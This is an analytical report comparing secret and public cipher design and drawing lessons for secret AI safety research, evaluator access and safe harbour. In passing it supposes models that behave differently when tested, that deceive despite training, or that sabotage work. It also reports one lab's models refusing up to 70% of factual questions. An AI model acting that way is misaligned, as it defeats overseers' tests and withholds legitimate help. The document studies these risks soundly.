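The table compares fourteen designs from the earlier sections. "Years secret" is the time from a design's completion or first use until outsiders could read it. Several of these figures are approximate.

| Design | Years secret | How it came out | Who found the main flaw | From exposure to first break | From break to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
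| COMP128 | 10 | leak and SIM cards | outsiders | 1 day | over 12 years |
| A5/1 | 7 (outline), 12 (exact) | leak, reverse engineering | outsiders | same year | no withdrawal date by 2022 |
| A5/2 | 10 | reverse engineering | outsiders | same year | 8 years |
| GEA-1 | 23 | anonymous source | outsiders | published together | banned 8 years before the full break |
| CRYPTO1 | 13 | reverse engineering | outsiders | under a year | new cards still appeared in 2020 |
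| TEA1 | 26 | extraction from a radio | insiders knew, outsiders published | published together | under way since 2023 |
| Infineon's RSA library | at least 5 | inference from its keys | outsiders | published together | 9 months in Estonia |
| Skipjack | at least 5 | NSA declassified it | nobody | no full break | not needed |
| Soliloquy | 7 | GCHQ published it | GCHQ | broken before exposure | never in use |
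| SHA-0 | none | published | NSA | under 2 years | at once |
| DES | none | published | outsiders (short key) | known before adoption | 24 years after adoption |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | none | published | outsiders | known before publication | 7 years after the public warning |
| SIKE | none | published | outsiders | 11 years | never a standard |
| HAWK | none | published | outsiders, with an AI model | 3 years | withdrawn the next day |

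Outsiders took between 5 and 26 years, with a median of 12, to obtain the first seven designs without their owners' consent. They then usually broke the designs within a year. SIKE remained unbroken for 11 years in public and Rainbow for 17, but weak public designs such as Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA have been broken as quickly as those seven were once exposed. Specialists tend to find the easy attacks soon after they start work on a design, and secrecy mainly delays that start.

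Secrecy had much less effect on how long repairs took. DES, which was public, stayed in use for 24 years, three times as long as A5/2 did after it was first broken. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it. The number of existing users explains these differences better than openness does. Public competitions therefore help by exposing many flaws before a design has users.

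There are exceptions on both sides. Skipjack, TEA2 and TEA3 were secret for years, and outsiders still have no practical attack on any of them. GCHQ itself found the fatal flaw in Soliloquy, and the NSA corrected SHA before outsiders knew what was wrong. On the open side, the danger of GSM's shared session key went unnoticed in a public document for more than ten years, and NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG after outsiders had explained the possible backdoor. The successes of secret development came mostly from agencies that employed skilled people to attack their own designs. There is little sign that the makers of COMP128 or CRYPTO1 did this on a comparable scale.

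### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

Ross Anderson, the Cambridge researcher who had co-written the first attack on A5/1, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Any advantage for one side must then come from a departure from those conditions. He took his model from software testing, where people find the obvious bugs first and the remaining ones become increasingly hard to find.

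Suppose an hour of testing has a small chance ε of exposing a particular bug. The bug survives t hours with probability e^(−εt). In a large, well-tested program, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so difficult bugs far outnumber easy ones. Adding up ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all the possible rates gives the program's total failure rate:

E ≈ K/t

K is lower when the initial code is better. Doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate.

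If the owner hides the design, each bug becomes λ times harder to find. Testers who also lack the design then accomplish in t hours only what open testing would in t/λ hours. Someone with the design would find the remaining bugs at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But attackers without it work λ times more slowly, so their rate is K/t, the same as in the open system. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

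The figures below assume 10,000 hours of testing, K = 1 and λ = 5. The third row follows from the same formula but is not one of Anderson's cases.

| Who has the design | Hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 |
| Neither | 10,000 |
| Only attackers, after a leak | 2,000 |
| Only testers | 50,000 |

The third row resembles the commercial ciphers, which had little expert testing while they were secret and then faced attackers who knew everything about them. An intelligence agency aims for the fourth row, because its staff test with full access and its enemies have none. Anderson thought this advantage would disappear in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than a few dozen insiders. A classified cipher has no outside testers, so its designers keep the advantage of λ but have to do all the testing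 themselves. In this example, they lose that advantage if they do only a fifth of the testing that an open design would receive.

The model assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one immediately. A radio with a lot of software comes fairly close to meeting the first assumption, but a cipher does not, because it may have only one flaw, which may be fatal.

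Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to many others. Anderson gives the example of the cryptographic processors that protect bank customers' PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After the first attacks appeared in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Something similar happened to GSM's ciphers.

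Owners also do not fix bugs immediately. IBM used to repair bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team gave one supplier nine months' notice of a flaw, and the supplier spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. More testing does not make a system safer if its owner ignores the reports, as the users of Dual_EC_DRBG discovered.

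The testers' motives matter too. Anderson observed that evaluators paid by the manufacturer are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or research students, which fits the failure of Infineon's certification. But users of open systems tend to do too little testing, because they gain from other people's testing whether or not they contribute. Hall and colleagues report a similar concern that the beneficiaries of open-source software have too little incentive to develop it.

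One departure from the ideal favours attackers in any system. If a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found that particular bug. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that publishing and fixing such bugs may do more harm than good, because each repair hardly improves the software, while anyone who has not installed it becomes an easy target. His point that repairs bring little improvement does not apply to most of the ciphers here. The NSA, for example, made SHA much stronger by adding a single rotation. His point about uninstalled repairs fits the owners of MIFARE Classic cards well, since they could not install a repair at all.

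### Swire's model of disclosure

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and cryptographers distrust it. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but the next one will walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, and badly if attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn.

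Anyone can buy a mass-produced chip that contains a secret cipher, test it at home as often as they like, and publish the result. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire's model has a variable, L, for how much attackers learn from each attack. He ranked L only as high or low, so the model can be used to sort cases but not to calculate how long to keep a secret.

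Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. A secret attack on a cipher is more like the camera, because an eavesdropper who deciphers recorded messages leaves no trace. This helps explain how differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years even though it had shaped the public design of DES.

The defender can also keep changing the hidden defenses, so that every attack is a first attack. In cryptography, this can be done by changing keys. In 1965 an aircraft carrying about a ton of American cipher material crashed. Boak told his students that the loss cost money and caused confusion but had a negligible effect on security, because the NSA replaced the missing keys before anyone used them. GSM operators could not have replaced a leaked cipher in 200 million phones as easily. Princeton CITP pointed out in reply to Swire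 that the military often has no key to change either. It cannot encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the route secret.

In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The two answers give four situations, and three of the cases fit as follows:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
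|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source: the attack on HAWK |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: differential cryptanalysis, as the NSA saw it in 1974 | Information sharing: the design of CRYPTO1 |

HAWK had no users to attack, so publishing its flaw did not help criminals, and NIST and the designers learned that the scheme was too weak. CRYPTO1 is harder to judge because publishing the cipher made attacks far easier but also alerted building owners that their locks were unsafe.

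How to classify differential cryptanalysis depends on who counts as a defender. The NSA mainly wanted to protect the American government and read foreign traffic, and it had already helped to protect DES, so in its view publication would have helped only the other side. But the designers of FEAL-8 and Snefru were also defenders and needed to know about the attack. If their users count, the case belongs under information sharing. Most disputes over secrecy in the earlier sections, such as NXP's with Radboud University, had a similar cause.

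Swire concluded that secrecy suits an organisation that can identify its defenders and order them to install a fix. Disclosure is more useful when many independent users cannot all be reached privately. By this test, an army's ciphers are good candidates for secrecy, but those of GSM and TETRA are not. In his earlier paper, Swire warned that monopolies and government agencies tend to hide more than is good for society because they face little pressure from competitors. TEA1's customers, for instance, could not discover its real strength by comparing products.

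### What the record leaves out

The known cases are not enough to estimate how often secret ciphers fail. Nobody outside the agencies can count the ciphers that stayed secret. Those that became public mostly came from cheap products that outsiders could buy, and researchers often chose them because they already looked weak. An attack is also easier to publish than a report that a cipher seems sound. These biases may make secret designs look worse than they are.

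Many of the commercial ciphers also had disadvantages unrelated to a lack of reviewers. Export rules limited A5/2 and GEA-1, NXP's customers wanted a chip that cost half a euro, and several designs dated from the 1980s or 1990s, when hardware was slow. It would be unfair to compare them with AES, which drew on two decades of public research. Public ciphers from the same period, such as FEAL-8, were often weak too.

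However, some of these disadvantages are hard to separate from secrecy. Secrecy led users of GEA-1 to think it was strong even though export rules had made it weak.

Counting known failures makes open development look worse than closed development that discards just as many bad designs. Anyone can look up every failure in NIST's competitions. Closed groups presumably also discard many designs, but they rarely publish them, with exceptions such as Soliloquy.

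Anderson suggested that a better test would be to follow a program that had split into open and closed versions. The TETRA ciphers come closest to this, because outsiders can compare what people knew before and after publication. But the ciphers did not go through closed and open review at the same time, and most of the public review is only a few years old.

### The NSA's own practice

The NSA is the hardest case for anyone who thinks secret development must fail. It has employed far more cryptanalysts than any company in the table, and its ciphers had to resist the Soviet Union. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015), a mailing-list post, contains passages from Boak's 1981 lectures. Boak said the agency had traditionally assumed that hostile codebreakers were at least as good as its own. It had also considered treating cipher machines as unclassified when they held no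 key. That policy would make sense only if the machines, like Skipjack, stayed secure after an enemy had examined them.

The NSA nevertheless kept its designs classified, and Boak gave several reasons. Apart from true one-time systems, which never reuse a key, the agency could not prove that any of its ciphers was secure. It could say only that they resisted every attack its staff, with their "finite resources and brains", had thought of. Soviet mathematicians might do better, but they would first have to find out how a cipher worked. Someone who stole a key might still need the machine. According to Boak, the Soviets had reportedly offered $50,000 for an American system called PARKHILL, so they evidently valued its design.

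Boak's best evidence came from the NSA's work against Soviet ciphers, which the agency was spending tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of working hours to understand. Soviet secrecy had greatly delayed its attacks on some communications and prevented attacks on others. Boak was arguing for tighter secrecy and gave no individual examples, but he was describing his own agency's failure, which makes the claim more credible. A foreign army's cipher machine is much harder to buy than a phone, and none of the commercial cases shows a benefit this large.

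Boak also acknowledged the limits of a closed group. In his 1966 lectures, he told newcomers that they were "a mere handful" of analysts who had to outthink an opposing force perhaps 100 times as large. By 1981 he thought that the agency was much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at designing secure ones, and that its engineers preferred new problems to repairing old equipment. Classification also made equipment harder to ship, store and maintain.

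In 1981 the NSA did not consider DES, the only published cipher that the government had approved, good enough for its most sensitive traffic. Boak explained that DES was meant for unclassified data and that its designers had not had an opponent as powerful as the Soviet Union in mind. But in June 2003 the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for American classified networks, approved AES for secret information and, with keys of 192 or 256 bits, for top secret information, provided the NSA reviewed each product first. The NSA's 2022 list of algorithms for these networks, CNSA 2.0, still includes AES, along with the lattice schemes that NIST standardised as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

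The NSA approved AES for top secret data, which suggests it believes a cipher can protect such data even when every enemy has the full design. This is strong evidence that a good cipher does not need a secret design, but weaker evidence that public review is better than the agency's own, because the NSA could examine AES with methods that outsiders may not know before approving it. The agency also had practical reasons to adopt a public standard, since commercial products are cheaper and allies can use them too. For some especially sensitive information, it has kept a set of classified ciphers called Suite A.

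### How much time secrecy bought

The median of 12 years for commercial designs overstates what their owners gained, because it measures the time until researchers published. Criminals or foreign agencies may have had designs such as TETRA's and Megamos Crypto much earlier.

Much of the delay also came from a lack of interest. Once someone tried, CRYPTO1 required only ordinary equipment, and TETRA took less than a year. A secret can last 25 years because few people look for it, but it may last only months once someone does, and its owner cannot know when that will happen.

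Companies went to court to keep flaws secret for longer, with mixed results. Volkswagen's injunction delayed the Megamos paper by two years. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an order against reporting flaws in cash machine systems, which Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses. The three published the attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded their technical report more than 110,000 times.

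AI models will probably shorten the time further. They could help with some of the slow steps in reverse engineering, such as reading machine code, looking for programming errors and tracing the wires of a circuit, which Nohl's team did by hand. Other steps, such as polishing a chip or measuring how long a radio takes to decrypt something, still require equipment and physical access. The clearest results so far, including the attack on HAWK, concern published designs, so they are better evidence that AI will speed up breaking a design after it is exposed than that it will speed up the exposure of hidden designs.

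In Anderson's model, better tools for reverse engineering reduce λ. This makes no difference if neither the testers nor the attackers have the design, because λ cancels. But if only the testers have the design, it reduces their advantage. If λ falls from 5 to 2 in the earlier example, the attackers need 20,000 hours instead of 50,000. The manufacturer of a radio or car that will stay in service for 20 years has to allow for the tools attackers will have by then.

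## What the record implies for secret AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Companies and governments keep some of this research secret. If the research resembles cryptography, they risk missing corrections that outsiders would have made, as the makers of COMP128 and CRYPTO1 did for years, though they may also manage without those corrections, as the NSA did with Skipjack.

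Whether outsiders can check secret AI safety work depends on what the developer keeps secret. Anyone can probe a safeguard in a public chatbot, much as Nohl's team probed a smart card. But outsiders may never be able to recover unpublished research on how to train a safer model from anything that reaches the public. They got hold of the phone, card and radio ciphers largely because somebody sold devices that contained them. They learned of GCHQ's public-key methods and of Soliloquy only when GCHQ chose to publish. Unpublished safety research is closer to the GCHQ cases, so nobody should count on outsiders to correct it against its owner's will.

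### The comparison with computer security

Hall and colleagues compare cryptography and AI directly. They write about openness in AI generally, but the three parallels they draw also apply to secret safety research.

The first concerns threat models. Security engineers write down which threats a system should resist, under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have worked harder on what a system protects against than on what it does not. Hall and colleagues want a description so complete that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it. TETRA's customers had no such description when they bought TEA1, which had an 80-bit key but only 32 bits of strength. An AI company could publish one without revealing how its safety methods work.

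The second parallel is the benefit of many reviewers. Software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, but many now pay for the reports. AI companies are at an earlier stage. Many prominent AI products have terms of service that forbid or discourage tests that would reveal flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact their findings. In the longer version of their paper, Hall and colleagues add that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone publishes an attack, and that a good attack paper also suggests a repair.

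Their third parallel is public trust. Most people cannot judge encryption or AI, and often cannot avoid them, for instance when an employer or a welfare office uses them. People therefore depend on standards, certificates and experts who are free to examine these systems. Companies have little incentive to be this open because few customers ask for it.

Hall and colleagues admit that much of the security community's approach survives as "folklore and institutional memory", with few written records. The cases in the earlier sections support their view of how flaws are discovered, but give less support to their view of how flaws are repaired. Outsiders explained the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST kept the algorithm for six more years.

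They also describe several differences between the fields:

- A cipher's design is separate from the messages it protects, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data. Publishing the data can expose private information and create legal trouble for the developer.
- A flaw in an AI model can affect many groups with conflicting interests, including the people whose data went into it, so it is harder to decide whom to tell first.
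- Protecting the privacy of training data can make a model perform worse, and a change that improves one property may unexpectedly damage another.
- Developers train and test models against numerical measures of success. Publishing a measure makes it easier to game, and Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security.

### Arguments for keeping safety work secret

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing AI research freely could intensify a race between developers, leaving them less room to slow down for safety. He was more favourable to openness about safety, and thought it desirable to let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

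*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues against applying the disclosure customs of computer security to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's owner can write a fix and send it to every user. AI research may reveal how to exploit weaknesses that are harder to fix, such as people's readiness to believe a convincing fake. Owners of MIFARE Classic cards also faced a flaw they could not easily fix. The paper's argument is strong for research that shows people how to misuse a model, but much weaker for a finding that a safety method does not work, unless the finding also shows how to exploit the failure.

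The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, went further than either. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend, and feared that its discoveries might also help people build more powerful AI.

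Soares illustrated this with two mathematical ideas. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be, but it does not make ordinary calculations faster. If alignment results were like this, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A theory of alignment might have similar consequences, and Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind a given insight would be. He therefore favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

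His other reasons concerned how people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew their ideas would stay private. Clifford Cocks had similarly found his colleagues at GCHQ more willing than academics to share half-finished ideas. Soares also wanted his staff to spend their time doing research instead of explaining it. He compared their early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which other physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a few equations.

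MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting researchers and attracting donors, it would help other groups less and get less scientific feedback, and it would have to pay for the secrecy itself. But Soares thought outsiders were not gaining much from its published work anyway. Machine-learning researchers did not use MIRI's theories, and he often met readers who had deeply misunderstood its papers. Opening a design to scrutiny achieves little if nobody qualified wants to study it, which was the case for many of the 69 post-quantum submissions.

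Companies often have more ordinary reasons for secrecy. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind, OpenAI and others restricted what their staff could publish from about 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that the process influenced which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous person's account, but if it is typical, the companies get the drawbacks of secrecy without the benefit MIRI hoped for, because researchers who expect a hostile review will also avoid awkward ideas.

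### What became of MIRI's secret research

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw MIRI's decision as a useful experiment. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes him as saying that it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project, begun in 2017, had looked for a practical basis for AI that would be easier to align than systems built by the usual machine-learning methods. Neither Soares nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

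Blaming secrecy for this failure would be unfair, because most ambitious research fails, and Soares was just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. MIRI's leaders also recognised the failure themselves within about three years, which is less time than GCHQ took to reject Soliloquy. Some MIRI staff kept trying to rescue the project.

Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful to others. GCHQ's account of Soliloquy's failure helped academics sort sound lattice schemes from unsound ones, but MIRI described its project only in general terms and warned that the work it published was unrepresentative of its research overall. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, in some areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, what failed and why. A group with the same idea today could spend years repeating the work.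 Outsiders might also have answered the question that Soares could not, since they could spot an error in the theory without sharing the researchers' hopes for it.

The expected loss of funding did not appear at first. Donors gave MIRI more than $6 million in 2020, enough that it held no formal fundraiser that winter. These donations were a poor test of the secret research, because most of that research was not public. MIRI later changed course for reasons other than funding. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and it now concentrates on warning the public and policymakers about the dangers of AI.

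Clark's experiment therefore produced only one data point, which is hard to interpret. MIRI's main fear was that its insights would speed up AI, but because the research failed, no one can tell from it whether that fear was justified.

### Proving that a safety method has failed

An attack on a cipher usually has a clear result, as the one on HAWK did. Some safety claims are just as easy to test. If a filter is supposed to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making a poison, anyone who gets correct instructions from the chatbot has broken the filter.

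Many claims about AI safety are hard for an outsider to disprove. Suppose a company trains a model not to deceive its users and then finds no deception in its tests. The training may have worked, but the tests may also have been too easy, or the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. An outsider who suspects that the training failed has to find a situation in which the model deceives someone, then convince the company that this is deception and not an ordinary mistake, and that it would matter in real use.

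Outsiders can therefore expect more disputes like the one over Dual_EC_DRBG, in which NIST treated a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. An AI company under pressure to release a product could easily do the same. Even if the research were published, somebody would still have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to delay a release and who bears the burden of proof.

The same difficulty makes secrecy more dangerous, because a closed group can keep believing in a bad method for longer. MIRI told applicants in 2018 that its more practical work gave clear feedback, such as whether a program passed an automatic check or whether a proof existed. Researchers can use such checks to learn whether they have solved the problem they wrote down, but not whether it was the right problem. Outsiders are particularly useful here because they do not share the group's assumptions. Blaze found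 the flaw in the Clipper chip by looking at police access, which the reviewers of Skipjack had set aside.

Hall and colleagues describe how data anonymisation began with a similarly vague goal. Companies and governments used to remove names from sensitive data, call the result anonymous and sometimes publish it. From the late 1990s, researchers identified individuals in such data, including records released by AOL and Netflix, which persuaded organisations to take the risk seriously. In 2006, while this work continued, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, a mathematical definition that lets people reason precisely about certain risks of identification. Outsiders had begun to correct the field before it had such a definition, but they needed published data to do so. If the companies had kept their data and methods to themselves, the mistaken confidence in anonymisation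 might have lasted much longer.

### Secrets that nobody can change

Kerckhoffs's principle relies on a key that users can change, and an AI model has no equivalent. Its most valuable secret is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Training the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and training new weights does not make a stolen copy of the old ones useless. Keeping weights secret is therefore closer to hiding a troopship's route than to hiding a cipher, and the record of the secret ciphers is a weak argument for publishing weights.

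The cryptographic record is an argument for publishing safety methods. Some of these, such as the filters on a chatbot, have to withstand attackers who try repeatedly and share what they learn. By Swire's reasoning, hiding such methods will delay attackers only briefly. A company may still have good reason to hide the details while it fixes a flaw, but it should assume that attackers will work them out.

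Repairs are easier than they were for GSM when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the company can replace it for everyone in a day. This makes it safer to publish a flaw soon after the repair. The company cannot replace models whose weights people have already downloaded. Developers may also have no repair to offer, because nobody knows how to remove the flaw through training without causing another.

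IBM's and the NSA's silence about differential cryptanalysis is a close precedent for MIRI's fear that safety research reveals too much. That silence mainly harmed people who used ciphers designed without knowledge of the attack. A careless AI developer could harm people who never chose its product, so a company that keeps a good safety method from its competitors puts everyone at greater risk, including its own customers. This argument assumes that the method only makes AI safer. If it also makes models much more capable, publishing it could help the careless developer more than it protects anyone. Companies therefore have to decide case by case, and those with a commercial interest in secrecy are poorly placed to decide alone.

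### What an evaluator needs to see

A company can invite outside evaluators as a middle course between secrecy and publication. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, examine what each side needs to know and wants to hide. They say a privacy problem exists when one side needs something that the other wants to keep private, and they call it a mutual privacy problem when this is true in both directions.

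| Information | Why a developer may hide it | Why an evaluator may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | it may want to test one version and sell another | to know that the results apply to the product |
| Version without safeguards | it could help people do harm | to measure what the model can do and how well the safeguards work |
| Training data | cost, privacy, copyright | to tell real ability from memorised answers |
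| Architecture and training methods | competitors could copy them | to explain bad behaviour and suggest repairs |
| Weights and internal calculations | thieves could copy the model | to run more powerful tests |

The evaluators' own secrets have no good parallel in cryptanalysis, because an attack on a cipher still works after it is published, while a set of test questions loses its value if the developer trains the model on them, deliberately or by accident. The questions may also be dangerous in themselves, for instance if they concern cyberattacks. Yet evaluators often have to send them to the developer's servers, where the company could record them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements neglect this problem, and that people cannot fully trust the results until evaluators have protection.

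They suggest that each model version could have an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, such as a hash of the weights. The company could publish the hash before the evaluation, and an inspector could later check that the weights had not changed. The inspector would still need access to the company's servers to confirm that customers receive the same model.

### What outsiders found in 2025

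In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company could question the other's models with some safeguards relaxed, but learned little about how the other had trained them. The models were already in use, so the tests came too late to prevent a bad release. Still, each company was a skilled critic with a reason to look hard for flaws, and Anderson thought such critics more effective than evaluators paid by the manufacturer.

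METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had more access. For its August 2025 report, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, it could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about the training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not know what the report would have contained without it. Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the reasoning. Such a review can correct an argument before others rely on it, but readers have to trust METR about anything the public cannot see.

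### Delay, confidential review and safe harbour

Delayed publication suits a flaw that the developer can repair, because the company can fix its model before the public learns what went wrong. The delay needs a fixed end, since a company that can decide when it is ready has little reason to hurry. No repair will make publication safe in the cases that worry MIRI, and the researchers may need years to see where an idea leads. They could still publish their failures sooner than their successes. A short account of what they tried and why they gave up would spare others the same work, and a method that does not work is less likely to make AI more powerful. MIRI also considered sharing results only with selected groups that it trusted to be careful, which would give it at least some reviewers with different assumptions.

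Confidential review is a better fit for work that is too dangerous to publish. The reviewers of Skipjack reached a sound verdict, but only with much help from the NSA, while certified laboratories missed two serious flaws in Infineon's chips. These cases suggest that AI companies should give reviewers enough time and access to run their own tests, and that someone other than the company should choose and pay them. Reviewers should also publish what they examined, what they left out and whether they disagreed, even if the details stay secret, because the public may otherwise mistake a narrow check for a general guarantee.

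A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, even if it did not invite them, as long as they test its products in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed this for AI in 2024. It would remove some of the barriers that Hall and colleagues describe, and it might have spared the Radboud group its court case over CRYPTO1. A company loses little by making this promise, since criminals ignore the terms of service anyway. But it protects only tests of systems that outsiders can already use. To examine unreleased models and unpublished research, outsiders still depend on an invitation, a leak or a decision to publish.
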